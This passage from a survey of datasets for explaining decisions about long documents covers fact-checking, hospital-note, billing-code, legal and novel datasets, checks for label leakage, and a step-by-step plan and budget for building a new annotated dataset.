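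Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, compared these artificial justifications with the genuine summaries, found them worse and discarded them. Their version, LIAR++, has 6,451 items, with articles averaging 1,132 tokens and justifications averaging 150. It is about half the size of LIAR-PLUS, so the five-sentence rule may have been used often, although other filtering could explain part of the difference. They kept the verdict sentences, so the texts are intact but usually end with the rating. This is fine for training a system to explain a rating it already has, as long as no classifier is given the justification.

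Russo and colleagues also collected 1,838 items from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization. Full Fact displays its verdict separately from the article, so the verdicts needed no extraction rule and are cleaner. They average only 39 tokens, for articles of about 804. For a claim that Covid-19 vaccines cause a form of immunodeficiency, the verdict is "False", followed by a sentence explaining that the claim is based on a misuse of infection rates. Such verdicts are suitable for training a system to write one or two sentences for social media, but they can't serve as references for explanations of several paragraphs.

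*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) introduced PUBHEALTH, a dataset of 11,832 health claims with articles that average about 700 words. In 2021, *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* described PUBHEALTH and LIAR-PLUS as the only two datasets of real claims with short justifications, which helps explain why later research relied on them so much. Kotonya and Toni took the material from eight websites and did not control for what each site's "explanation" was meant to do.

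The best items are real explanations. For example, the claim that expired pancake mix is dangerously toxic is labeled a mixture of true and false. The fact-checker explains that mold in the mix can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, but that expired mix isn't in itself dangerous to healthy people.

In other items, the explanation gives no reason for the label. For news stories from the Associated Press and Reuters, Kotonya and Toni used the headline as the claim and the first paragraph as the explanation, and they assumed that every headline was true. For example, one claim is that officials warned the public of possible measles exposure in Pennsylvania, and its explanation is that state health authorities are warning the public about possible measles exposure in Pennsylvania. These two agencies supply 4,103 of the 6,176 claims labeled true.

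A further 2,403 claims come from Health News Review, a site that rated the quality of health reporting with stars. Kotonya and Toni converted zero to two stars into "false", three into "mixture", and four or five into "true". These labels therefore reflect the quality of the reporting rather than the truth of the claim. The remaining 5,326 claims, or 45% of the dataset, come from fact-checking sites.

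The mixture of sources also lets a model guess many labels without assessing the claim. Kotonya and Toni's published counts imply that a program that always guessed the most common label for an item's website would be right for 7,699 of the 11,832 claims, or 65%. Their best model, which read the claim and a selection of sentences from the article, reached 69.7% on the test set. It didn't receive the name of the website, but news agency stories and fact-checks differ so much in style that it could often have inferred the type of source. Zarharan and colleagues later obtained better results with larger models that read summaries of the articles, so the website isn't the only useful information. But anyone who evaluates explanations on PUBHEALTH should report results for the fact-checking sites separately.

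### Choosing among the datasets

Only PredEx and HKJudge offer large amounts of reasoning from long documents, and neither provides it as a separate, newly written text. The explanations in the fact-checking datasets are in the writer's own words but are a few sentences long.

| Dataset | Input and average length | Explanation | Source of the explanation | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILDC | Indian Supreme Court judgment, 3,231 tokens | Marked sentences for 56 of 34,816 cases | Legal experts | Small test of highlights |
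| PredEx | Indian judgment, 4,504 tokens | Passages of the judge's reasoning for 15,222 cases | Law students copied them from the judgment | Finding the reasons in a finished judgment |
| Swiss annotations | Facts section, about 350 words | Facts for and against the outcome in 108 cases | Two law students and a lawyer | Checking whether a model weighs both sides |
| HKJudge | Hong Kong criminal judgment, 1,632 tokens | Labeled reasoning, about 540 tokens, in 4,000 judgments | The court; graduate students labeled the sentences | Building pairs of facts and reasoning |
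| LIAR-PLUS | PolitiFact article, 904 words | 89 words for 12,836 claims | Automatic extraction from the end of the article | Claim classification, its original purpose |
| LIAR++ | PolitiFact article, 1,132 tokens | 150 tokens for 6,451 claims | The article's own summary, left intact | Summarizing finished fact-checks |
| FullFact | Full Fact article, 804 tokens | 39 tokens for 1,838 claims | The website's separate verdict | Very short summaries |
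| PUBHEALTH | Health article, about 700 words | A short text that varies by website, for 11,832 claims | Automatic collection from eight websites | Health claims, using only the 5,326 from fact-checking sites |

### Checking a dataset for leakage

The following checks take a few days at most, and the first two need no model.

1. List what a person would have had before making the decision, and remove everything else from the input. For an appeal, this means keeping the facts, the parties' arguments and the lower court's ruling. For a claim, it means using the sources that the fact-checker consulted instead of the finished article.
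2. Search the input for verdict words and for the publisher's own definitions of its ratings, then read at least 50 random items to find paraphrases. If deleting a verdict leaves a broken sentence, rewrite the passage or drop the item.
3. Train a simple classifier on information that shouldn't be enough to predict the label, such as the name of the website or the claim alone. Do the same with the last tenth of the document. If any of these predicts the label almost as well as the full input, find out why. The end of a document may contain legitimate evidence, so a high score there is a reason to read it and not proof of leakage.
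4. Find the sentences in the input that closely match the explanation. Evidence can stay, but remove any conclusions that the judge or fact-checker drew from it.
5. If the evidence comes from the web, check whether it includes existing fact-checks. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) offers a classifier for this purpose, which recognized 98.5% of LIAR-PLUS justifications as text from fact-checkers. It detects where a text came from, so it can miss an ordinary news story that repeats a fact-checker's verdict.
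6. Record the source and extraction rule for every item, and report results separately for each.

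## Using explanations that annotators made for research

In its written reasons, a court answers the questions that mattered to it. Researchers who hire annotators can choose what to explain, what the model may read and how much evidence to mark. But they have to pay for every explanation, so most of the resulting datasets are small, contain only marked passages, or limit the explanation to a sentence or two.

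### Diagnoses in hospital notes

*DiReCT* contains 511 notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from more than 40,000 intensive care patients. The notes cover 25 disease categories in five medical fields. A model receives six parts of each note, from the patient's main complaint to the test results, and must give a diagnosis and explain it. Wang and colleagues removed any text that revealed the diagnosis.

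Physicians first turned published guidelines into a graph for each category. Each graph starts with a suspicion, branches toward the possible final diagnoses and lists the findings that justify each step. Nine physicians then wrote the triples of observation, reason and diagnosis for each step on the path to the known diagnosis. Three senior experts checked the results. The notes have 8.5 observations on average, from 4.3 in gastroenterology to 11.9 in neurology.

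One of the notes describes a patient with a hemorrhagic stroke, which is bleeding in the brain. The graph for stroke has one branching point. "Suspected stroke" leads either to hemorrhagic stroke or to ischemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off the blood supply. The note mentions amaurosis fugax (a temporary loss of vision) and a thalamic hematoma (a pool of blood deep in the brain). The physicians linked these two observations to different steps:

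- The loss of vision supports only the suspicion of a stroke.
- The hematoma supports the final diagnosis, because it shows that there was bleeding.

The written reasons are usually short. One example in Wang and colleagues' scoring prompt is "Acute bleeding is one of the typical symptoms of hemorrhagic stroke." An explanation with 8.5 reasons of that length has about 100 words of written reasons, plus the copied observations.

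GPT-4 Turbo found both observations in this note but took the loss of vision as the criterion for ischemic stroke, treated the hematoma as a lesser clue, and gave the wrong diagnosis. Its reading of the symptom had some basis, since amaurosis fugax usually comes from reduced blood flow, but the visible bleeding should have outweighed it. A dataset with only highlights would have credited the model for citing the right evidence, whereas the links let evaluators see that it was wrong about what the evidence proved.

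Each note in the dataset has only one diagnosis, and each observation supports only one step, whereas many hospital patients have several illnesses that share symptoms. In 73 of the notes, the physicians found no decisive evidence for the recorded diagnosis, so they added one observation to each. For a patient with bacterial pneumonia, for example, they added a test result that identified the bacteria. The published files mark these notes, so anyone who wants only authentic records can leave them out.

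The unaltered versions of the 73 notes don't contain enough evidence to justify a final diagnosis, so they can also test whether a model stops before giving one. With only the diagnostic paths, GPT-4 Turbo stopped before a final diagnosis in 7 notes and reached the recorded diagnosis in 24, sometimes with poor reasons, such as citing a cough as evidence of bacterial pneumonia. When it also had the criteria for each step, it stopped in 13.

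How a model is asked for an explanation can matter as much as the note. GPT-4 Turbo found 29% of the physicians' observations when Wang and colleagues had it diagnose the patient and extract all the evidence from the whole note at once, and 49% when it went through the note's six parts separately. Current models probably do better, but an evaluator should still use the same procedure for every model in a comparison.

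### Evidence for billing codes

Hospitals label each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and insurers pay according to those codes. A professional coder has to find text in the patient's record that justifies each code. Datasets of this evidence contain highlighted text without written reasons, but they have the longest medical inputs.

For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), two teams of two professional coders annotated hospital records for two months. The inpatient team annotated 302 charts averaging 19,372 tokens. They marked sufficient evidence, so they could stop once they had enough to justify a code. The other team, which specialized in billing for doctors' services, marked complete evidence, meaning every passage that supports a code. This took much longer, so they finished only 52 of the charts, which averaged 11,116 tokens in the notes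 they used. The inpatient team marked about 1.2 spans per code, compared with about 3.4 for the other team. Most spans were about two tokens long, such as the name of a disease.

Before the main work, the two coders in each team independently annotated the same three charts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the other team. After discussing their differences, both teams scored above 0.95. Cheng and colleagues found that some of the disagreements were not real, because the coders had marked the same or similar evidence in different places. Others arose because one coder was inexperienced or because some codes were optional.

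A model can score poorly despite citing valid evidence if an evaluator compares it with a single marked span. Suppose a discharge summary mentions type 2 diabetes in the patient's history, lists the diabetes drug metformin, and repeats "T2DM" among the final diagnoses. The annotator marks only the mention in the history, then moves on to the next code. A model that cites the final diagnosis scores zero, even though its evidence is valid. If it cites all three passages, only a third of its evidence counts as correct. A model that cites one of the three at random would match the reference a third of the time, so its score would look like that of a model that is usually wrong.

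*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) introduces RD-IV-10, a dataset more densely annotated than MDACE. Medical professionals annotated 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, averaging 1,691 tokens. They marked direct and indirect mentions of a condition, as well as drugs and other relevant details. RD-IV-10 has 35.9 spans per document, compared with 14.1 for discharge summaries of similar length in MDACE. It also has more spans per code (about 2.4 compared with 1.2), and its spans are longer (5.4 tokens compared with 2.1).

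Much of this gap comes from MDACE's instructions, not the quality of its coders. The figure of 14.1 combines both teams. If each chart has one discharge summary, Cheng and colleagues' published counts imply about 11 spans per summary from the inpatient team and about 30 from the team that marked complete evidence. Evaluators who must use MDACE can therefore avoid part of the problem by choosing the 52 charts with complete evidence marked, though that is a small sample.

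Even those charts don't contain all the valid evidence. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) checked whether the inpatient team's evidence was a subset of the complete evidence, as the instructions would suggest. The two teams assigned 331 of the same codes in the notes they both annotated, but the inpatient evidence was a subset for only 55. The check was for strict subsets, so it may have excluded codes for which both teams marked exactly the same words, but the overlap is still surprisingly small. The inpatient marks were not concentrated near the beginning of the documents, so an evaluator can't assume that coders marked the first mention.

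Beckh and colleagues also estimated how often a valid citation fails to match. They compared evidence from two coding models with the inpatient marks in 61 discharge summaries. The better model matched at least one marked word in roughly 80% of cases. Two of the researchers read the cases with no match and judged that the model's words meant the same as the marked ones in 46% of them for the better model and 53% for the other. These figures are rough, because the two researchers had only basic medical knowledge and saw the phrases without context, but they suggest that about half of the apparent errors were not errors.

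Comparing only the words of each phrase, and ignoring its position, would recover some of these matches. This works well for high blood pressure, where the 133 spans that coders marked contained only 8 different phrases, but badly for a history of nicotine dependence, where 20 spans contained 19. One of those 19 was just "in the distant past", which doesn't justify the code without the words about smoking earlier in the sentence. An evaluator should look for such fragments before counting a model's longer citation as too long.

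MDACE also poses a problem for testing models trained on the hospital's original codes, because its coders assigned codes from scratch. Li and colleagues found that only 37% of its codes overlap with the originals, compared with 93% in RD-IV-10. When they checked a trained model's eight most confident codes per document, 78% were correct by the original labels but only 55% by MDACE's. Changes in coding rules and missing notes, rather than mistakes by the model, explain some of the difference.

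RD-IV-10 is therefore the better choice for discharge summaries. Only MDACE is suitable for a whole hospital record, because 71% of the evidence in its complete charts comes from documents other than discharge summaries, such as physicians' notes and radiology reports. Faithfulness tests that delete the cited evidence also need every valid mention, because hospital records repeat so much information.

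All three medical datasets use MIMIC records, which require credentialed access. Wang and colleagues did not share the notes with third parties and ran GPT-4 on a private instance, so an evaluator should arrange a similar setup before testing a commercial model.

### Statutes that apply to a case

The "explanations" in a dataset may also be highlighted passages. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,623 case descriptions from the Supreme Court of India with 7,450 explanations, about 4.6 per case. A model reads the facts of a criminal case and predicts which of seven sections of the Indian Penal Code apply, including those on murder, rioting and cheating. Each explanation is a passage that legal experts marked and linked to a section.

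In one case, three men try to cross a farmer's land, quarrel with him and kill him with axes and part of a plough. The experts linked the description of the attack to murder and rioting. The link to murder is easy to understand, but the link to rioting is unclear because Indian law defines rioting as violence by an assembly of at least five people, and the passage names three attackers. The experts may have had a good reason for linking the passage to rioting, but the dataset has no text in which they could explain it.

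Two postgraduate legal experts annotated the same cases for each section. Adhikary and colleagues compared their passages with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and ranges from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.79. To decide which pairs of annotations needed a more senior expert, they had a senior expert review 50 pairs without seeing the scores. Of the pairs that scored below 0.75, 90% needed a decision. They therefore sent every pair below 0.75, about 37% of cases, to the senior expert, who chose the better annotation or combined the two. For the rest, they kept the annotation with more detailed legal reasoning.

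This method uses an expert's time efficiently, and a builder of a new dataset could copy it. But since both experts copied passages from the same text, a high ROUGE-L score means only that they chose similar passages. Two experts could mark the same sentence for different reasons and still score 1.

The experts also left out cases in which a section was initially applied but did not stand. PROSLEX therefore doesn't test whether a model can explain why a charge fails, which is often the harder question. The inputs are also fairly short, averaging about 820 tokens based on the published counts. Only the cases on rioting and on destroying evidence average more than 1,000. The annotation cost 94 rupees per document, roughly one US dollar, and the total of 152,562 rupees used up the project's entire budget.

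### Claims about novels

Paying annotators to read a novel costs more than paying them to write an explanation of it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) avoided the reading cost by hiring people who had already read the books. Its dataset, NoCha, contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels averaging 127,000 tokens. Each pair has a true claim and a false one that differ in a single respect. A model receives the whole book with one claim at a time and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

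In one pair, the true claim is that a character can't work out what type of portal a key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the object is actually the cure for a poison, not a key. The explanation is one sentence long, but writing or checking it requires knowing much of the plot.

The researchers recruited 18 freelancers through Upwork, a hiring website, and five volunteers, three of whom also wrote the paper. Most of the books were published in 2023 or 2024, so a model's training data was less likely to include them or text about them. The freelancers earned $3 to $5 per pair and wrote 6 to 10 pairs an hour. Other people who had read the same books then checked 152 claims and agreed with 148 of the labels.

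The total cost was $3,330, which is very little for documents of this length. Reading an average book takes at least 8 to 10 hours, so at the lowest hourly rate of about $18, paying one person to read each of the 67 books would have cost more than $9,600. But the published total leaves out the researchers' own time. Two of them each spent about 160 hours on questions to annotators and quality control, which would add about $8,000 at $25 an hour.

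Karpinska and colleagues had annotators examine 121 of the pairs to determine how much of the book was needed to verify each one. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, and a longer passage was enough for 39.7%. The remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book. The six commercial models labeled 59.8% of the sentence-level pairs correctly, compared with 41.6% of the pairs that needed the whole book. The sample covers only eight books, but these shares differ greatly from those in most long-context datasets, where one piece of information is usually enough to answer a question.

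Three of the authors also read the models' explanations for seven books that they knew. They counted how often a model gave a wrong justification for a correct label:

| Model (2024) | Correct labels with a wrong justification |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.9% (13 of 77) |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% (15 of 69) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.3% (13 of 46) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.0% (27 of 60) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.9% (27 of 41) |

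The counts are too small to rank models with similar scores, but they show that a correct label was weak evidence of a correct explanation. For example, one false claim about a novel by Nora Roberts describes a character named Owen as Trey's cousin, when he is Sonya's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labeled the claim false, but its explanation treated Owen as Trey's cousin and gave a different reason, that Owen wasn't really trying to solve the mystery. An evaluator who looked only at labels would have missed this error, as would most people who had not read the book.

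These figures describe models that are now more than two years old. The best model in the original test, GPT-4o, labeled 55.8% of pairs correctly, and OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 67.4% by early 2025. *Narrative World Model* (2026) reports more recent results from a different test. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175 of 176 questions about fiction correctly when it was given the relevant chapter. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176, though it had helped decide the benchmark's correct answers. When an ordinary search system chose the text, both models answered only 17.6% correctly. Current models can evidently understand a chapter of fiction well enough to answer questions about it. The test did not score explanations, so it doesn't show how often these models give a wrong reason for a right answer. It also doesn't show how they handle claims that depend on a whole book.

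Most of NoCha isn't public, which is its main drawback for someone choosing a dataset. The books are under copyright, and the researchers wanted to keep the claims out of training data. They released only a sample based on classic novels, which models have probably seen in training.

The annotations in *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) are public, but users have to buy the books. It was the same research group's first dataset made by hiring people who had read recent novels. Models wrote 130 summaries of 26 books averaging 121,000 tokens, and GPT-4 divided the summaries into 3,158 claims. Fourteen readers judged whether each claim was true to the book. They added quotations as evidence, and for 1,513 claims they also wrote a reason. In one summary, a model described a character's "brief affair" with a doctor in Bangkok, and the reader rejected this because the two are married in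 the book.

The written reasons average 38 tokens, with a maximum of 281, and the quotations average 195. Each reader also commented on every summary as a whole. These comments average 155 tokens and often point out what the summary omitted. Readers received $200 per book for about 11 hours of work, so the dataset cost $5,200, or about $1.65 per claim.

The readers' comments show why highlights are a poor fit for some claims about a book. One reader wrote that some claims were so general that 20 or 30 quotations would have fit. Another found it easy to judge a claim about the book's treatment of colonialism, but hard to find one passage that proved it. A third wrote that the accurate citation for claims about an author's style would be the whole book. The readers found no evidence to quote for 107 claims. When Kim and colleagues gave models only the readers' quotations, the models judged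 the claims less accurately than with passages from a search or with the whole book. The quotations made sense to people who remembered the story, but on their own they often didn't give the models enough information.

Book reviews are another possible source. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 new books averaging 121,000 tokens, each with an average rating and several reader reviews arranged by topic. A review gives reasons for an opinion of a whole book, which few other datasets offer. But it explains one reader's opinion, while the rating is an average over many readers, so a review that complains about a slow plot can't explain why a book has 4.5 stars.

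### Explanations and errors made by models

Since human explanations of books are short and scarce, some researchers have had models write them. For *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025), models wrote 19,000 true and false claims about 479 out-of-copyright novels averaging about 90,000 tokens, with an explanation for each claim. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote claims from a whole book at once, only 26.9% of a sample were free of errors, and 28.9% had explanations that cited the wrong chapters.

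Pham and colleagues therefore had models condense each book first. Claude wrote an outline of each chapter, reducing the book to a tenth of its length, and GPT-4o wrote a short summary of the whole book. Claude then chose two or three events from the outlines, wrote a true claim and a false claim about them, and explained which chapters supported the answer. Of 66 sampled claims, 83.3% were free of errors and 4.6% had explanations that cited the wrong chapters. Each claim cost 5 cents, compared with about $1.70 for a human-written claim in NoCha.

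The researchers also report that 98.5% of the explanations were supported, but a language model checked them against the chapter outlines from which Claude had written them, not against the books. If an outline misstated an event, the explanation could repeat the mistake and still pass.

The claims also seem easier than human-written ones. After training on CLIPPER's data, a small Llama model improved from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha, not far above guessing. Pham and colleagues suggest that people write about details that an outline leaves out. CLIPPER is a cheap source of training data, but an evaluator who used its explanations as references would be comparing one model's explanations of a book with another's.

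Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, used models to create errors instead of explanations. Their method takes a fact from the first act of a story, has a model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and joins the original first act to the rewritten later acts. In an invented example, a sailor who can't swim at the start of a story swims ashore at the end. The model under test must detect whether the story contains such a plot hole and, if it does, mark both the sentence with the error and the earlier sentence it contradicts.

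People checked each plot hole before it entered the dataset. The main set has 414 stories averaging 731 words, and a longer set has 200 stories averaging 2,703 words. Most models of early 2025 performed close to chance in deciding whether the longer stories had a plot hole. Ahuja and colleagues used marked sentences instead of written explanations, which they considered hard to score even with a correct answer available. This loses little information for plot holes because the two contradictory sentences together nearly amount to the explanation. The method would also suit contracts or hospital notes in which one statement contradicts another, but it can't produce reference explanations for labels that depend on many weak signs.

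### Which resources have long explanations

In the table, a long input has about 1,000 tokens or more, and a long written explanation has at least 300 tokens on average. For comparison, the table includes e-SNLI and HKJudge, a dataset of Hong Kong court judgments. HKJudge meets both conditions only if a dataset builder separates the facts from the court's reasoning.

| Resource | Average input | Explanation | Long input | Long written explanation |
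|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 16 tokens | One short text per pair | No | No |
| PROSLEX | About 820 tokens | 4.6 marked passages | No, except for two of the seven sections | No |
| DiReCT | 1,075 tokens | 8.5 observations, each with a short reason | Yes | No |
| RD-IV-10 | 1,691 tokens | 35.9 marked spans | Yes | No |
| FlawedFictions, longer set | 2,703 words | Marked sentences that contradict each other | Yes | No |
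| MDACE, complete evidence | 11,116 tokens | 107 marked spans | Yes | No |
| MDACE, sufficient evidence | 19,372 tokens | 13 marked spans | Yes | No |
| CLIPPER | 90,437 tokens | Model-written reasoning about two or three events | Yes | No |
| FABLES | 121,467 tokens | Reasons of 38 tokens, with quotations | Yes | No |
| NoCha | 127,324 tokens | A short text by a reader of the book | Yes | No |
| HKJudge, after splitting | About 960 tokens of facts | About 540 tokens of the court's reasoning | Yes, barely | Yes |

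## Building a new dataset of long documents and long explanations

None of the datasets above pairs long documents with multi-paragraph explanations that people wrote for the purpose, so someone who needs such a dataset has to build it. The order of the steps matters because changing an early choice later means paying people to reread every document.

### Step 1: Choose a task that needs several parts of the document

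If one sentence is enough to determine the label, the explanation will be short even when the document is long. In a dataset of official reports on railway accidents, for example, annotators could justify the date of a derailment in one line. But whether a maintenance company was at fault may depend on an inspection log, a contract in an annex and the company's own statement.

A pilot with about 30 documents can test whether a task's labels usually depend on more than a single quotation. One annotator justifies each label with as little quoted text as possible and records the evidence scope (a sentence, a passage or the whole document). A second person sees only the quotations and chooses a label. If a single quotation is usually enough for the second person to choose the right label, the builder needs a different task. Karpinska and colleagues paid $2 a pair, or $242 in total, to have evidence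 scope recorded for 121 pairs of claims about novels, so the check is cheap. With only 30 documents, if one quotation is enough for half of them, that share could be off by 18 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a bad task but not to choose between two similar ones.

The pilot also shows how people naturally explain the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise studying this before collecting free-text explanations. If everyone in the pilot compares what the contract required with what the company did, the instructions can ask for both.

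### Step 2: Choose documents that models have not memorized and that you can publish

For novels, these two aims conflict, as NoCha showed. New decisions by courts, regulators and public inquiries are often easier to republish, though the builder should check the terms of each source. These documents become less novel as companies train new models, so it helps to keep some private or to add new ones every year.

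Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, built a set of 1,124 questions about 273 documents averaging 24,561 tokens. They first gave the questions to six models without the documents and discarded those that the models could answer. With only two labels, six models guessing independently would all be right on 1 item in 64. Real models often make the same guess, so dataset builders should read the items that all the models get right before discarding any.

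Another useful test is to search the web for the answers. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) did this for a sample of 70 questions from *LongBench v2*, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts. They searched for up to 15 minutes per question and failed to find 67 of the answers. Answers about accident reports might be easier to find, since newspapers cover both the accident and the verdict.

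The builder also has to remove any private information and, to prevent label leakage, the report's own conclusions. Feng and colleagues removed 41 of their original 1,300 questions after a check for personal data.

### Step 3: Fix the form of the explanation

Free text suits a task like this, which needs outside knowledge, but several paragraphs of it are hard to check. Annotators should therefore link each statement to the passages behind it and mark it as a fact from the document, an inference or outside knowledge. In the invented derailment case, the core of an explanation might look like this:

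| Statement | Type | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The log records no inspection between March 3 and the derailment on June 5. | Fact | Inspection log |
| The contract required an inspection every month. | Fact | Annex to the contract |
| The company missed its inspections in April and May. | Inference | The two facts above |
| Cracks of this kind usually grow for months before a rail breaks. | Outside knowledge | Engineering handbook |
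| An inspection in April would probably have found the crack. | Inference | The statements above |
| Flooding closed the line throughout May. | Fact, against the label | Company's statement |
| The flood excuses the missed inspection in May but not the one in April. | Inference | The statements above |

With these marks, an evaluator can tell a model that misread the contract from one that read it correctly and overlooked the flood.

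Annotators need a rule for telling the types apart, such as the one Feng and colleagues wrote for the models they tested. Under that rule, a sentence with a number, date, name, quotation or claim from the document is factual and needs a citation, while a sentence that only calculates or infers from facts already cited does not. Evidence from short texts suggests that annotators can also identify outside knowledge consistently. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations of sentence pairs into eight types of reasoning, two of which rely on knowledge of the world. Two annotators who classified 201 explanations reached a kappa of 0.862. Agreement may be lower for long explanations, where one sentence often mixes types, so the builder should measure it in the pilot.

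### Step 4: Decide how much evidence to collect

Annotators finish much sooner if they can stop once they have enough evidence, and their explanations are still good enough for training. But as the MDACE hospital records showed, an evaluator needs all the evidence to test the effect of deleting it or to compare a model's passages with the annotator's. A reasonable compromise is to collect enough evidence for every document and all the evidence for a random fifth of them.

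Annotators should also give the strongest evidence against the label and explain why it doesn't change the label, or say they found none. A good way to ask is "Why was the company at fault rather than not at fault?" In 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović knew of no dataset with free-text explanations of why one label applied instead of another.

### Step 5: Recruit people who know the document or the field

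Reading is the main expense for very long documents. The average novel in NoCha has 98,587 words and takes about 6.6 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Paying two annotators and an adjudicator $18 an hour each to read it would cost about $355 per book. Karpinska and colleagues avoided that expense and paid about $42 per book for the claims and explanations.

It is therefore better to recruit people who have already read the document, if there are any. They still need a searchable copy, since readers remember a plot better than its wording. A few test questions can show whether they remember enough. The method also works outside fiction. Bai and colleagues asked annotators to upload papers, textbooks and other files that they had read or used. But the method fails when the builder needs particular documents that hardly anyone has read, such as accident reports. For those, the builder has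 to pay people with training in the field to read them.

Annotators should be paid by the hour, because paying per item rewards people who stop reading early. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators who marked and explained contradictions between peer reviews of scientific papers were paid hourly and could work at most six hours a day.

If the labels come from an existing source, annotators should give their own answer before they see the recorded one. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an annotator who doubts a label may only be guessing at its explanation.

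### Step 6: Collect several explanations for some documents

Even sentence pairs often have several valid explanations. In *LiTEx*, 1,002 pairs from e-SNLI had three human explanations each, and for 61.2% of the pairs these explanations used more than one type of reasoning. Annotators can highlight the same words but reason differently. For one pair, two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

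A third or fourth explanation is most useful where the case is contestable, and models can help find those cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 93% of texts that different models labeled the same way, but on only 60% of texts where the models disagreed. The builder could have several models label every document and send the ones they disagree on to another annotator. This method can miss documents where everyone reaches the same answer for different reasons, so half of the extra explanations should go to documents chosen at random.

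### Step 7: Check and adjudicate

The guide to working with expert annotators in *Thomson* (2026) recommends that they work independently before any discussion and afterwards reconcile only selected cases. The adjudicator then opens every link, checks each inference and looks for evidence that both annotators missed. If both explanations are valid, the adjudicator should correct mistakes in each but keep them separate, because merging them would lose the variety between them.

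An adjudicator needs enough time to read the document, which the reviewers of *LongBench v2* mostly didn't have. On questions about single documents with a median length of 51,000 words, they answered correctly 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and took a median of 8.9 minutes. At 250 words a minute, they could have read about 2,200 words in that time, or 4% of such a document, and would have needed 3.4 hours to read all of it. They had search tools and could answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. They earned 25 yuan per review, which comes to about 170 yuan an hour at their actual speed and about 7 yuan an hour for someone who read the whole document.

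These results are weak evidence of what careful readers can do. The researchers also sent questions back for revision if a reviewer solved them within three minutes or if all three screening models answered correctly, which lowered the human score further. OpenAI's o1-preview beat the experts by 57.7% to 53.7% on the whole set, but the experts were working in a hurry. There is the same reason to doubt a dataset whose "human-verified" explanations rest on ten-minute reviews of book-length documents.

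A quick check works better when the reviewer already has the evidence. Bai and colleagues compared 70 answers with the evidence annotators had cited and found 68 completely correct. However, a reviewer who reads only the cited passages can't notice relevant information elsewhere in the document, such as a flood mentioned on another page.

To look for such omissions, Feng and colleagues had four people review 150 cases from three models' answers. In 4 cases, the original annotators had missed evidence that the answer required. In another 16, a model had found a valid duplicate. This audit takes little work and is worth copying, but it seems to catch missed evidence only when a model cited it. The annotators had spent 260 hours on the main task, whereas reading each document once at 250 words a minute would take about 335 hours. For labels that depend on the whole document, some adjudicators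 should read all of it.

### A budget for 500 documents

Suppose each document has 5,000 words, two annotators explain it independently, and one adjudicator checks both explanations. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- Everyone reads at 250 words a minute, so one reading takes 20 minutes.
- An annotator needs another 40 minutes to mark passages and write, and an adjudicator needs another 20 to compare and correct.
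- Annotators earn $30 an hour and adjudicators $50. *DLawBench* (2026) gives rates of about $25–40 for legal annotation and $40–60 for validation by legal experts.
- A tenth of the documents turn out to be unusable. Feng and colleagues discarded 135 of 1,300 questions during annotation and adjudication.
- Coordination takes 320 hours at $25 an hour, the same estimate as for the researchers' time on NoCha.

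| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, 60 minutes each per document | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| One adjudicator, 40 minutes per document | 333 | $16,667 |
| A third explanation for 100 documents | 100 | $3,000 |
| Complete evidence for 100 documents, 30 extra minutes for each of two annotators | 100 | $3,000 |
| Replacements for 56 unusable documents | 149 | $5,227 |
| Pilot with 30 documents | 80 | $2,800 |
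| Eight hours of training for ten annotators | 80 | $2,400 |
| Coordination | 320 | $8,000 |
| Total | 2,162 | $71,094 |

This comes to about $142 per document. It leaves out software, taxes and recruitment fees.

The time per document is the least certain assumption. Annotators in *When Reviews Disagree* took 30–40 minutes per pair of reviews, so an hour for 5,000 words is plausible. But the legal experts who wrote questions and reference answers for *PLawBench* (2026) averaged three hours per item. At that pace, the first line of the budget would rise from $30,000 to $90,000.

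Wages also vary by country. *LexPilot* (2026) reports that experts with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour in China. If everyone earned that rate, the first two lines would fall from $46,667 to $20,000. Published totals can also leave out the most expensive work. In *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for finding contract clauses, two experienced attorneys and a student rated each item, but only the students were paid.

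The easiest way to save money is to adjudicate fewer documents. Adjudicating only 37% of them, the share that Adhikary and colleagues sent to a senior expert, would save $10,500. For written explanations, the builder should choose which documents to adjudicate by differences in the labels and inferences, as well as by how little the cited passages overlap.

### Letting a model write the first draft

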